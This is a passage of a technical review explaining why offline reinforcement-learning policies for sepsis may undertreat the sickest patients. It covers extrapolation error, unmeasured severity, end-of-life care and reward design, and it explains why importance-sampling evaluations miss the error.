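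The network has only one dose term for all patients, so it applies the same 4.5 difference to the severe state. The high dose is worth −3 there, so the network's estimate for zero dose is −3 + 4.5 = 1.5. That would correspond to 45 per cent mortality without treatment, but the true figure in the example is 90 per cent.

Changing the rewards does not correct this network. With rewards of 1 and 0, zero dose averages 0.15 more than the high dose among mild patients, and the network's estimate for the severe state is 0.55 for zero dose and 0.40 for the high dose. The starting value makes no difference either, because the three recorded averages fully determine the fourth. The next table shows the Q-values in the severe state for each set-up.

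| Method | Rewards for survival / death | Starting value | High dose | Zero dose | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 15 / −15 | 0 | −3 | 0 | Zero |
| Table | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | High |
| Table | 15 / −15 | −15 | −3 | −15 | High |
| Additive network | 15 / −15 | Any | −3 | 1.5 | Zero |
| Additive network | 1 / 0 | Any | 0.40 | 0.55 | Zero |
| True values | 15 / −15 | None | −3 | −12 | High |

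The additive network also explains better than a table why the recommended treatment would be minimal rather than just lower. Suppose that, in the usual grid of 25 treatments, clinicians gave every patient in the severe state the top level of vasopressor, with varying amounts of fluid. The 20 untried treatments all involve less vasopressor, and in a table they would tie at 0. Only five of them involve no vasopressor, and only one involves neither drug, so a random choice among the 20 would rarely be the minimum. A network that has learned from mild patients would tend to pick the minimum, because the mild patients who received neither drug did best.

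The networks used in actual sepsis studies are more flexible than this. Raghu and colleagues used a "dueling" network, which separately estimates the quality of the patient's state and the advantage of each dose, then combines them. Its advantage estimates can vary with the state, so it could in principle represent a drug that only severe patients need. But it lacks examples of untreated severe patients from which to learn that they need the drug.

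Moderately ill patients might supply some of that information. If untreated patients died more often than treated ones at SOFA scores of 10 to 14, a flexible network could extend the trend to a score of 18 and correctly favour treatment. If clinicians already treated nearly everyone at a score of 10, the network would have to extrapolate from much healthier patients. Raghu and colleagues kept Q-values between −20 and 20. This prevents extreme estimates but does not help here, because 1.5 and −12 are both within the limits.

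Research on image and text models gives another reason to expect a favourable guess. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that their predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input, which is the average training answer if the network was trained to minimise squared error. In the invented records, only mild patients went without a vasopressor, so the average answer for zero dose is 13.5, even further from the truth than 1.5.

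Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make their models more cautious. In one task, a correct label earned +1, a wrong label −4, and abstaining 0. An arbitrary label loses points on average, so a model that falls back on averages will abstain when an image is unfamiliar. With vasopressors, falling back on averages would be unsafe because most patients who receive none survive, which would make a zero dose look safe even for the sickest. It is uncertain how far a sepsis network would do this, because the records include severely ill patients and lack only those who received no vasopressors. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the tendency, including inputs designed to fool a network.

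### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues coined the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values given to combinations of state and action that are missing from the data. This error comes from a mismatch between the combinations the new policy would produce and those in the records. They list three sources of the mismatch, all of which have counterparts in intensive care.

Gottesman and colleagues describe the first source of error, absent data. Without similar examples, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Fujimoto and colleagues call the second source model bias. An algorithm estimates what happens after a treatment from the outcomes in the records, so if only three severe patients went untreated, its estimate for all untreated severe patients depends on those three. The third source, training mismatch, can cause errors even when the data are sufficient. Training reduces the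 average error over all the records, so a network can fit the many mild patients closely and the few severe ones poorly.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from the same data at the same time, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an algorithm learned from a million steps taken by a well-trained expert. It soon overvalued actions that the expert would not have chosen and so began choosing them, and its value estimates grew without limit.

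The expert experiment is the closer parallel to hospital records, since clinicians are also competent and rarely try treatments they believe are harmful. However, the robot's actions are continuous forces, whereas sepsis researchers usually give the algorithm 25 fixed choices. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, repeated the test on Atari video games, which also have a fixed set of actions. They trained several algorithms on 10 million steps from a partly trained player, and the standard algorithms performed worse than that player. This happened even though the player had chosen its moves at random a fifth of the time in most games, which gave the algorithms more evidence about unusual moves than clinicians give about unusual doses.

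### How the error spreads to earlier decisions

Extrapolation error can make an untried treatment's estimated value too low or too high. An underestimate changes little, because the policy doesn't choose that treatment anyway. But an overestimate may give the treatment the highest value in its state, and the maximum in the Bellman equation then selects it. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that errors can therefore cause persistent overestimation even when they have no overall bias.

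van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower limit for this effect. Suppose that all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value $V_*(s)$, and that the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of $C$. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V_*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

For 25 treatments and a mean squared error of 3, the highest estimate is at least 0.35 too high. The overestimate is usually much larger. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −3 and 3, which gives the same mean squared error, the highest estimate is on average 2.77 too high. The theorem assumes that overestimates and underestimates balance out. They do not in the additive network, because the only wrong value is the one for zero dose, which is far too high.

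The overestimate then affects decisions made hours earlier. In the same invented example, suppose a less severe state has two common treatments, A and B. A leads to the severe state four hours later, and B leads to a state whose value the algorithm has correctly estimated as 1. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.99. The true value of A is 0.99 × (−3), or −2.97, and the value of B is 0.99, so B is better. But the network assigns the severe state a value of 1.5, its overestimate for giving zero dose there. It therefore values A at 0.99 × 1.5, or about 1.49, and recommends A.

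The records may contain thousands of patients who received A and thousands who received B. The policy still makes the wrong choice, and steers patients towards the severe state, because of a treatment that nobody received four hours later. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this with an inequality:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

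Here $\zeta_k(s,a)$ is the total error of a Q-value after $k$ rounds of learning, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ is the new error from the current round. The last term is the largest average error among the actions available in the next state, multiplied by the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, an error shrinks by 1 per cent for each window it is carried back. The error of 4.5 in the value of the severe state would still be 3.8 when carried back 17 windows, if every patient in those windows went on to reach that state.

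In practice, most patients who receive A do not reach the severe state. If one in ten does, the value of A rises by about 0.45 instead of 4.5. Severe states are rare in the sepsis records, so the error probably affects the sickest patients far more than those with mild disease. It would matter most in the hours just before a patient becomes critically ill.

Kumar and colleagues showed how errors spread in a small grid world where the learner must find a route to a corner. Large errors moved from squares and moves that the data barely covered to ones it covered well. In a simulated running task with expert data, the learner's actual scores were negative while its estimates were very large and positive, and adding more expert data did not correct this. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same two causes in learners trained on another learner's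 experience. Errors begin with actions that are too rare in the data, and the updates then amplify them. According to the paper, such errors can persist in neural networks even with unlimited data of the same kind.

### Why double Q-learning does not supply the missing evidence

To limit overestimates, Raghu and colleagues used a form of double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next treatment and another values it. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues found that treatment studies had relied almost exclusively on double Q-learning and related methods. They warn that these methods can still overvalue unseen treatments and select unsafe ones.

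In the original version of double Q-learning, each recorded step updates only one of the two sets of estimates, picked at random. If the first set overvalues a dose by chance, the second probably does not, so the overestimate largely disappears. This works when the two sets learn from different patients who received the same dose.

The invented records include no severe patients who received zero dose. Two additive networks trained on separate halves of these records would both learn that mild patients do better without the drug, and both would value zero dose in the severe state at about 1.5. Using one to check the other would therefore not change the estimate. The two networks in the deep version that Raghu and colleagues used are even less independent, because the second is a periodically updated copy of the first. Missing data aside, *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes that version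 as only a partial remedy for overestimation.

van Hasselt and colleagues had also kept extrapolation out of their main illustration. They fitted curves to the values of ten actions at selected points between −6 and 6, and showed that the highest curve usually lay above the truth while double Q-learning came much closer. Each curve lacked two neighbouring points, but always included both ends of the range, specifically to avoid extrapolation. An untreated severe patient lies beyond the end of the recorded range for zero dose. A more flexible curve, which passed exactly through every known point, produced larger errors between them, so a more powerful network is not an obvious solution either.

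### When the same gap would raise the dose

Clinicians already give patients in severe shock the upper levels of vasopressors, and the grid contains nothing above level 4, so nearly every untried option is lower than the usual dose. If clinicians had instead withheld a treatment from a group of patients who often died, the untried options would be higher doses.

Fluid can provide such a case. Suppose that clinicians give almost no fluid to patients whose lungs are already full of it, and that 60 per cent of them die. Giving almost no fluid then has a value of −3, while the cell for a large volume is empty and has a value of 0. A table would therefore recommend a large volume, which could drown these patients. An additive network would also recommend it if large volumes had gone with sufficiently better survival in other patients. For example, if large volumes were worth 4 points more than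 almost no fluid in those other patients, the network would value a large volume at −3 + 4 = 1 for the patients with fluid in their lungs.

The recommended dose can become extreme if the policy can choose any number instead of one of five levels. If a network learns that survival improves as the dose rises, it may extend this trend beyond every recorded dose, and the policy then chooses the highest dose allowed. The direction of the error thus depends on which doses are missing and how the algorithm estimates their value. The patients' severity matters mainly because poor outcomes lower the estimated value of the recorded treatments, making it easy for a missing dose to have a higher estimate.

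### How much of this applies to the sepsis policies

The proofs cover a narrow set of conditions. They show that an untried treatment keeps its starting value in a table, that choosing the best recorded average can favour rare options by chance, and that taking the maximum of inaccurate estimates produces overestimates. The experiments with robots and video games also show that neural networks make serious errors of this kind, and that these errors spread to earlier decisions. Neither the proofs nor the experiments involve patients or show that a sepsis network would err towards a low dose.

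For the sepsis policies, this explanation is still a plausible conjecture. Gottesman and colleagues offered it in a few sentences to explain what they had seen. Raghu and colleagues suggested only that there were too few severe patients, and did not mention a lack of untreated severe patients. The explanation requires that, at high SOFA scores, a zero dose has a higher Q-value than the usual treatment, but neither paper reports the Q-value of a zero dose at those scores.

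Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*. They attribute the failure of Raghu's network at high SOFA scores to overestimated values for treatments that were rare or absent in the records. They kept the same network and added conservative Q-learning, which penalizes high Q-values for such treatments. Above a SOFA score of 15, the new network recommended high vasopressor doses, much as clinicians did.

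We would expect this result if overestimation had caused the low doses. But the penalty favours whatever clinicians usually did, so it would have raised the doses even if they had been low for another reason. Kaushik and colleagues compared only the pattern of recommendations and did not report the Q-values either.

The results of Nanayakkara and colleagues for near-death patients also fit this explanation. Their records included untreated patients who died, and their networks did not tend to recommend minimal treatment. However, their study differed from the earlier ones in several other ways.

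A simple experiment could distinguish between the two versions of the mechanism: retrain Raghu's network with final rewards of 30 and 0 instead of 15 and −15, and raise the limits on the Q-values by 15. If the low doses disappeared, the starting values would be the likely cause. If they remained, the network would more likely be carrying over a pattern from healthier patients, as in the additive example, or responding to something else in the data.

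A policy can undertreat for reasons other than missing cases. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* reports a bias towards too little treatment, but the empty-cell error cannot explain it, because the paper's table-based algorithm could not recommend unrecorded doses. The paper traces the bias to states that mixed sicker and healthier patients.

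## What else in the records or the set-up could lower the dose?

Besides the data gap, the main explanation for low doses is unmeasured severity, which can make a policy recommend too little drug even when the records contain plenty of untreated patients. Clinicians give more drug to patients who are sicker than their recorded state shows, and those patients die more often, so the drug looks harmful. End-of-life care can also produce low doses, but mainly in models that imitate clinicians. Most of the modelling changes that researchers have tested raised the average dose, although they rarely examined the sickest patients separately.

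### Patients who look alike in the records

Gottesman and colleagues warn that an analysis that fails to adjust for severity can conclude that a treatment raises mortality when it actually lowers it. Suppose that 200 patients share one recorded state, but half of them are sicker than the measurements show. Clinicians can see this at the bedside and treat most of the sicker half. In these invented numbers, the drug lowers mortality in both halves:

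| Patients | Treated: number / deaths | Untreated: number / deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker half | 90 / 54 (60%) | 10 / 8 (80%) |
| Less sick half | 10 / 1 (10%) | 90 / 18 (20%) |
| All, as recorded | 100 / 55 (55%) | 100 / 26 (26%) |

The algorithm has only the last row. With rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death, it estimates the value of treatment as −1.5 and of no treatment as 7.2, so its policy recommends no drug. If clinicians followed that policy, 100 of the 200 patients would die, compared with 70 if they treated everyone. The true value of treatment is therefore 4.5.

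Every cell in this example contains data, and the starting values make no difference. Including ten times as many patients would produce the same wrong answer with greater statistical confidence. A rule against rarely recorded treatments would not help either, because half of the patients received each option.

Unmeasured severity can also make the data gap worse. Suppose clinicians never tried a moderate dose in this state, so its cell in the table still holds a starting value of 0. That value is below the full dose's true value of 4.5 but above the −1.5 recorded for the full dose.

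Emergency patients often have no earlier record in the hospital's system, according to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), so the data can lack their medical history. Treatment can also hide how sick a patient is. Two patients can have the same mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg even though one is not on vasopressors and the other needs a large dose to reach it. The SOFA score separates these two patients, but it does not distinguish a moderate norepinephrine dose from a very large one.

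*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* offers evidence that recorded states mix patients in this way. When the researchers grouped patients by their raw measurements and their treatment over the previous 12 hours, patients with and without septic shock often shared a state, but clinicians gave the two groups very different vasopressor doses. The researchers then weighted the same information by how closely each item was associated with treatment, diagnosis and death. In the resulting 200 states, the two groups' doses were much closer. The paper does not compare the doses that a policy would recommend under each grouping, so the size of the bias remains unknown. Some bias may remain after the regrouping, since a policy of no vasopressor and minimal fluid still had about the same estimated value as the clinicians' policy.

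Better grouping cannot recover information that nobody recorded. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) shows that very different accounts of a hidden factor can fit the same records equally well. In the example above, the last row could come from two kinds of patient and a helpful drug, or equally well from one kind of patient and a drug that more than doubles mortality. Pace and colleagues trained several models, each with a different explanation of the records, and measured how much their Q-values differed. In a sepsis simulator, adding data did not reduce these differences.

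Pace and colleagues also used real records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and hid variables such as age, weight and diagnosis. The disagreement was generally greatest for the most severely ill patients, the group in which the low doses have appeared. With nothing hidden, conservative Q-learning scored 68.2 and a model that imitated clinicians scored 65.4. With 14 variables hidden, they scored 59.3 and 59.6, so the advantage of learning from outcomes disappeared. Pace and colleagues do not report whether the affected policies gave too much drug or too little.

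A model that imitates clinicians is less exposed to this bias because it does not learn from whether treated patients died. In the example, it would predict treatment for half of the patients, the same share that clinicians treated, and would not estimate whether treatment caused harm.

Unmeasured severity can only change the ranking of doses that clinicians used. If every patient with a SOFA score of 18 received a vasopressor, unmeasured severity could make level 2 look better than level 4, but it could not make level 0 look good, because the records would contain no outcomes for that level. Recommending level 0, or no drug, in that state would still require a guess about how untreated patients would have fared.

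### When care turns from cure to comfort

Clinicians often stop life support once they and the family agree that it will not save the patient. In *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients*, this usually meant stopping circulatory support, or treatments such as blood filtration outside the body, or both. The records then show a falling vasopressor dose in a patient who is getting worse.

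In *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023) studied 1,259 patients who died in 2019 and 2020 at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC records. About 70 per cent had an order for comfort measures only, yet 52 per cent were still on vasopressors when they died. So clinicians could have withdrawn the drugs from at most 48 per cent, and from fewer if some patients never received them. The median time between a do-not-resuscitate decision and death ranged from about 8 to 11.5 hours across the racial groups for which the paper reports it. A typical sepsis study would divide that time into only two or three windows, but those windows make up a large share of dying patients' records.

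Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2019), in *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, examined 6,436 MIMIC-III patients who died within 30 days of admission to intensive care. Fewer than 1 per cent died after failed resuscitation, so they infer that the vast majority died because curative treatment had ended. This probably overstates how often clinicians stopped vasopressors, since a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order can die with the infusion still running. In the most severe third by an early version of the SAPS score, 25 to 29 per cent never received a vasopressor, so severe patients without vasopressors are more common than the usual account suggests.

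Practice elsewhere varies widely:

- In *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*, clinicians decided to withdraw treatment from 50.9 per cent of a group made up of patients who died or whose treatment had been limited.
- In *End-of-life decisions in Greek intensive care units*, only 3 per cent of 306 deaths followed withdrawal.
- In *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, clinicians in Singapore withdrew vasopressors or similar heart drugs from 1.8 per cent of all 8,907 patients, including survivors.

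The German and Greek figures have different denominators, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain fully. German records would give a model many more training examples of dying patients whose treatment had been stopped than Greek records would.

This affects the dose differently depending on what the model learns. Suppose 100 patients are in a very severe state. Clinicians continue the vasopressor in 40, of whom 24 die, and stop it in the other 60, all of whom die. An imitating model that predicts the most common choice recommends no drug, and one that predicts the average dose recommends 40 per cent of the usual amount. A value-learning model assigns a value of −3 to continuing the drug and −15 to stopping it, so it recommends the drug.

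Withdrawal of treatment is therefore a poor explanation for low doses in the Q-learning policies of 2017 and 2018, because it would push them towards more vasopressor. It may have done so in the near-death results of Nanayakkara and colleagues. It is a better explanation for low doses in models that imitate clinicians. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) use it to explain why one such model cut treatment as lactate rose, but they did not check this against records of who was receiving comfort care.

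The argument about value learning depends on the reward counting these patients as dead. In Siddiqui and colleagues' data, 398 patients left for a hospice, about one for every three who died. A reward for survival to discharge would count them as successes, and any whose vasopressors had been stopped would make stopping look safe. Gottesman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using deaths within 90 days. A reward based only on SOFA would create a similar problem, because stopping the drug can lower the score while the patient is dying.

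### Common zeros, coarse states and wide dose levels

Zero is by far the most common vasopressor dose, so a model trained to imitate clinicians can predict it nearly everywhere and still be right most of the time. A Q-network is less likely to default to zero because it predicts the outcome of each dose, not how often clinicians chose it. Frequent use makes the estimated value of a zero dose more precise without raising it. Frequency affects the recommended dose only indirectly, when the network generalizes from mild patients to sicker ones.

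An algorithm that reduces 47 measurements to one of 100 groups treats everyone in a group as the same patient, so it misses differences in severity within the group even when the hospital measured them. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the clusterings that agreed on only 26 per cent of treatments used current measurements alone and differed only in their random starting points. A patient could therefore be grouped with sicker people in one run and healthier people in another, and receive a different recommendation. The grouping affects the policy a great deal, but the experiment does not show that coarse groups lower the dose.

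Wide dose levels, such as the open-ended top level for vasopressors, mix patients in a similar way. Suppose half the patients at this level receive about 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 40 per cent of them die, while the other half need more than 1.5 and 90 per cent of them die. Overall mortality for the level is then 65 per cent. If 50 per cent of patients at level 3 die, the policy will prefer level 3 even for a patient who would have done best on 0.5.

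Long time windows hide the order of events. If blood pressure collapses in the fourth hour and staff start norepinephrine immediately, the average pressure for the window may still look acceptable. In the records, a fairly stable patient then seems to have received the drug and soon deteriorated.

### What happened when researchers varied the set-up

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested several of these choices on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients. They used the same general type of network as Raghu and colleagues. Their standard version worked in one-hour steps and included the total dose of each drug given so far. Its reward was the change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. A second network summarised each patient's history. This was either an LSTM or a GRU, two common designs for processing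 sequences, and Lu and colleagues had no reason to expect one to work better here.

The table shows the percentage of time steps with no vasopressor.

| Set-up | Clinicians | Policy using LSTM | Policy using GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour steps, past treatment included | 84 | 40 | 23 |
| One-hour steps, past treatment left out | 84 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-hour steps, past treatment included | 74 | 29 | 17 |

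Every version recommended vasopressors far more often than clinicians gave them, so the many zeros in the records did not make these networks default to zero. Leaving out past treatment raised the average recommended vasopressor dose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Lu and colleagues suggest that heavily treated patients tend to receive less from then on and also do worse, so a network that cannot identify them associates lower doses with worse outcomes. This is also unmeasured severity, but it raises the recommended dose, so missing information does not always lead to less drug.

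Vasopressor use was also more frequent with four-hour steps, but most of the increase may occur because a longer window is more likely to contain some vasopressor. The share of steps in which clinicians gave a vasopressor rose from 16 to 26 per cent, and the share for the LSTM version rose by a similar amount, from 60 to 71 per cent.

The averages hide a reversal between low-risk and high-risk patients. Among patients with SOFA scores below 5, the networks were five to seven times as likely as clinicians to give a vasopressor. Among high-risk patients, clinicians commonly gave the maximum dose of both drugs, and the networks rarely did. Lu and colleagues thus provide a second explicit report of undertreatment at high SOFA scores, after Gottesman and colleagues. They write that Raghu and colleagues had observed the same reversal, but Raghu and colleagues' 2017 paper does not state the direction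 of the mismatch. The new report is not fully independent, since it uses the same hospital's records as Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 paper and shares two authors with it. Rarely giving the maximum also does not mean that the networks gave little or nothing.

They suggest two causes: extrapolation to treatments that clinicians rarely gave such patients, and a failure to adjust for severity. Their results fit the second at least as well as the first. The networks overtreated mild patients and undertreated severe ones, as a policy would if it hardly distinguished between the two groups. If the networks had simply learned from healthy patients that giving no drug is best, they should have withheld it from mild patients too.

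These experiments also make it less likely that the 2017 policy's low doses came from its use of four-hour windows, its omission of past treatment or its reliance mainly on a reward for survival. In Lu and colleagues' tests, four-hour windows and the omission of past treatment increased vasopressor use, and long-term rewards led to more frequent high doses of fluid. The same choices might still lower doses for the sickest patients. Lu and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they were reported by SOFA score only for versions with hourly steps and past treatment included.

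Networks that differed only in their random starting weights recommended noticeably different vasopressor doses, even though their estimated values were similar. Long-term rewards made this variation larger.

### Rewards that favour less treatment

A reward can lower the dose because its designers want it to. *medR* builds this in with a reward of the form

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \lambda\, C(a)$$

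Here $\Phi$ is a score for the patient's health before and after treatment $a$, $C(a)$ is a penalty that rises with the dose, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Policies trained with this reward tended to give lower doses than policies trained with the usual sepsis rewards. The reward has no separate term for death, which could be a problem for the sickest patients. Suppose a high dose improves a dying patient's health score by only 0.02 in the next hour and carries a weighted penalty of 0.05. If later hours look the same, the policy will withhold the drug, regardless of how many untreated patients the records contain.

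Short-term rewards can reduce treatment even when they don't explicitly penalise it. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* first rewarded only survival, then added a reward for each fall in predicted mortality risk. The average recommended fluid volume dropped from 485 to 419 mL per four hours, and the policy used vasopressors less often in both sepsis and septic shock. Only the reward had changed, so it caused the difference. This is the most direct evidence that a modelling choice can lower the dose in shock, although the paper does not show that the lower dose was wrong.

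Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, also kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. A language model read the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV patients and scored each hospital course from 1 to 5, taking into account recovery and complications as well as survival. The researchers then trained a reward function to rank patients in the same order. This function favoured moderate over minimal treatment for SOFA scores above 15 and penalised higher doses for scores below 5. Rewards based on outcomes were associated with more aggressive treatment.

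This suggests that a reward can discourage overtreatment in mild cases without favouring minimal treatment in severe ones. But the reward function takes the dose as an input and is learned from ordinary records. If heavily treated patients have worse discharge summaries because they were sicker, the function may learn to penalise the dose itself. Unmeasured severity would then bias the reward before any Q-values were estimated. All of these policies also used conservative Q-learning, so the comparison does not show how the rewards would affect dosing without that safeguard.

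### How to tell these explanations from the data gap

The quickest check is to count how many similar patients received the recommended dose. If a policy recommends level 0 for patients with a SOFA score of 18 and almost none of them received it, the data gap is the likely cause. If it recommends level 2 and hundreds received it, unmeasured severity, wide dose levels or the reward are more likely. None of the reports of low doses at high SOFA scores gives this count.

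Researchers could then change one thing at a time, retrain the policy from several random starting points, and compare the doses for severe patients.

| Possible cause | Change | Result if this is the cause | Result if the data gap is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured severity | Add current and past doses to the state | Dose rises | Little change |
| End-of-life care | Remove windows after a switch to comfort care | An imitating model's dose rises | A Q-network's dose stays low or falls further |
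| Common zeros | Remove a random share of untreated mild patients | Dose rises | Little change |
| Coarse states or dose levels | Use finer states, or split the top level | Dose rises | Low dose remains, perhaps for more states |
| Reward design | Remove the dose cost or the short-term terms | Dose rises | Little change if the final rewards stay the same |

Clinicians may have stopped treating many of the severe patients who appear untreated in the records. The end-of-life test, which removes these patients from the data, is especially informative because the two explanations predict different results. An imitating model would have cleaner data to learn from, but a Q-network would lose the deaths from which it learns not to withhold the drug.

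At least some of the necessary labels exist. Ramazzotti and colleagues extracted do-not-resuscitate orders from MIMIC-III, and *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes collecting the dates and times of such orders from MIMIC-IV. A do-not-resuscitate order does not always mean that treatment has stopped, so researchers would also need to look for comfort-care orders.

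Unmeasured severity is the hardest cause to rule out, because researchers can adjust for every variable they know about and still miss others. They can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse a result, as *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* does for comparisons between policies. In the two-group example, the sicker patients were nine times as likely to receive the drug. Clinicians could judge whether a difference that large is plausible among patients with the same recorded measurements.

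A simulator could separate the two main explanations completely, because the researcher knows the true effect of every dose. The researcher would generate four sets of records, covering every combination of untreated severe patients included or left out and severity visible or hidden. Training the same Q-network on each set would show how much each problem lowers the dose, and whether the two together lower it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

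## Why do standard evaluations fail to catch the error?

Off-policy evaluation relies on the same kind of records as training. Those records include hardly any severely ill patients who went without vasopressors, so they contain few deaths that would count against a policy of withholding the drugs. Some methods leave out the severely ill patients who were treated, and others guess what would have happened to them without the drugs. In several published evaluations, a policy that never gives vasopressors or intravenous fluids has scored higher than the clinicians.

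### Reweighting old outcomes

Many sepsis studies use *importance sampling*, which relies on patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy recommends. It estimates the policy's value as

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $R_n$ is the total reward of patient $n$, and $w_n$ is that patient's weight. For each window $t$, the numerator is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians give it. The weight is the product of these fractions over the whole stay. Suppose a patient stayed for two windows and in each received a treatment that the policy always recommends and clinicians choose half the time. The weight is then 2 × 2 = 4, because the patient also represents three similar patients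 whom clinicians treated differently.

Most learned policies recommend exactly one treatment in each state, so the top of the fraction is 1 if the patient received that treatment and 0 otherwise. A mismatch in any window makes the whole weight 0 and removes the patient from the estimate. If the policy always recommends no treatment, only patients who received neither drug in any window remain.

Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies on MIMIC-III: a learned one, the clinicians' own, random treatment and no treatment. They used a weighted version of the method, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. The no-treatment policy appeared to do best. They explain that the untreated patients were already at lower risk, so the method predicted far fewer deaths than the policy would cause. The same bias may explain why a no-treatment policy beat the clinicians' policy in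 most of the AI Clinician's 500 models.

The invented patients used earlier show the size of the mistake. Suppose a hospital has 800 mild and 200 severe patients:

| Patients | Vasopressor | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | None | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Mild | High dose | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Severe | High dose | 200 | 120 (60%) |

Under the clinicians' treatment, 19 per cent of all patients died. Weighted importance sampling evaluates the no-treatment policy using only the 600 untreated patients, so it predicts a mortality of 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of all mild patients and 90 per cent of severe ones would die without the drug, the policy's true mortality is 22 per cent.

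The basic formula instead divides by all 1,000 patients. The severe ones have a weight of 0, so they count as if each had earned a reward of 0. With rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death, the no-treatment policy scores 10.8 and the clinicians score 9.3. With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy scores 0.76 and the clinicians score 0.81, so the ranking reverses, as the recommended dose did in the earlier table with an empty cell.

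Given enough data, importance sampling is right on average, but only if clinicians sometimes gave each kind of patient the treatment that the policy recommends for them. Adding more patients would not fix the problem in the example above, because clinicians treated every severe patient.

### How few patients count

Even where clinicians varied their treatment, most patients have a weight of 0 and don't count toward the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues' test set held 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above 0 under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for all patients. The researchers then tried a policy that always gives the treatment clinicians most often gave in each state, which is as close to current practice as a single-treatment policy can get. It matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 windows.

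Long stays drop out of the evaluation because the policy has to match every decision the clinicians made. If it agrees with them in 70 per cent of windows, and each window is independent, it matches 24 per cent of four-window stays but only 1 per cent of 13-window stays. A patient in prolonged shock, whose vasopressor dose changes level several times, is therefore among the least likely to be included.

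Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. Other studies use a stricter formula, which also accounts for how unequal the weights are:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten patients all have the same weight in the estimate, the effective sample size is 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, it is about 1.2, because one patient almost entirely determines the estimate.

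Two studies from 2026 found the same problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested several sepsis policies on 500 patients excluded from training.

| Study | Policy | Patients | Effective sample size |
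|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | Learned sepsis policy | 3,855 | 25 (0.6%) |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Clinicians' most common treatment | 3,855 | 167 (4.3%) |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* | Learned stroke policy | 44,894 | 93.6 (0.2%) |
| *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* | Learned sepsis policy | 500 | 1.0 (0.2%) |
| *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* | Random treatment | 500 | 1.0 (0.2%) |

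The first two rows count non-zero weights, so they would probably be smaller under the stricter formula. The stroke study cites 10 per cent as a common minimum for a reliable estimate, and its own figure is one forty-eighth of that, even though it had far more patients than the sepsis studies and trained its policy with conservative Q-learning, which discourages rare treatments.

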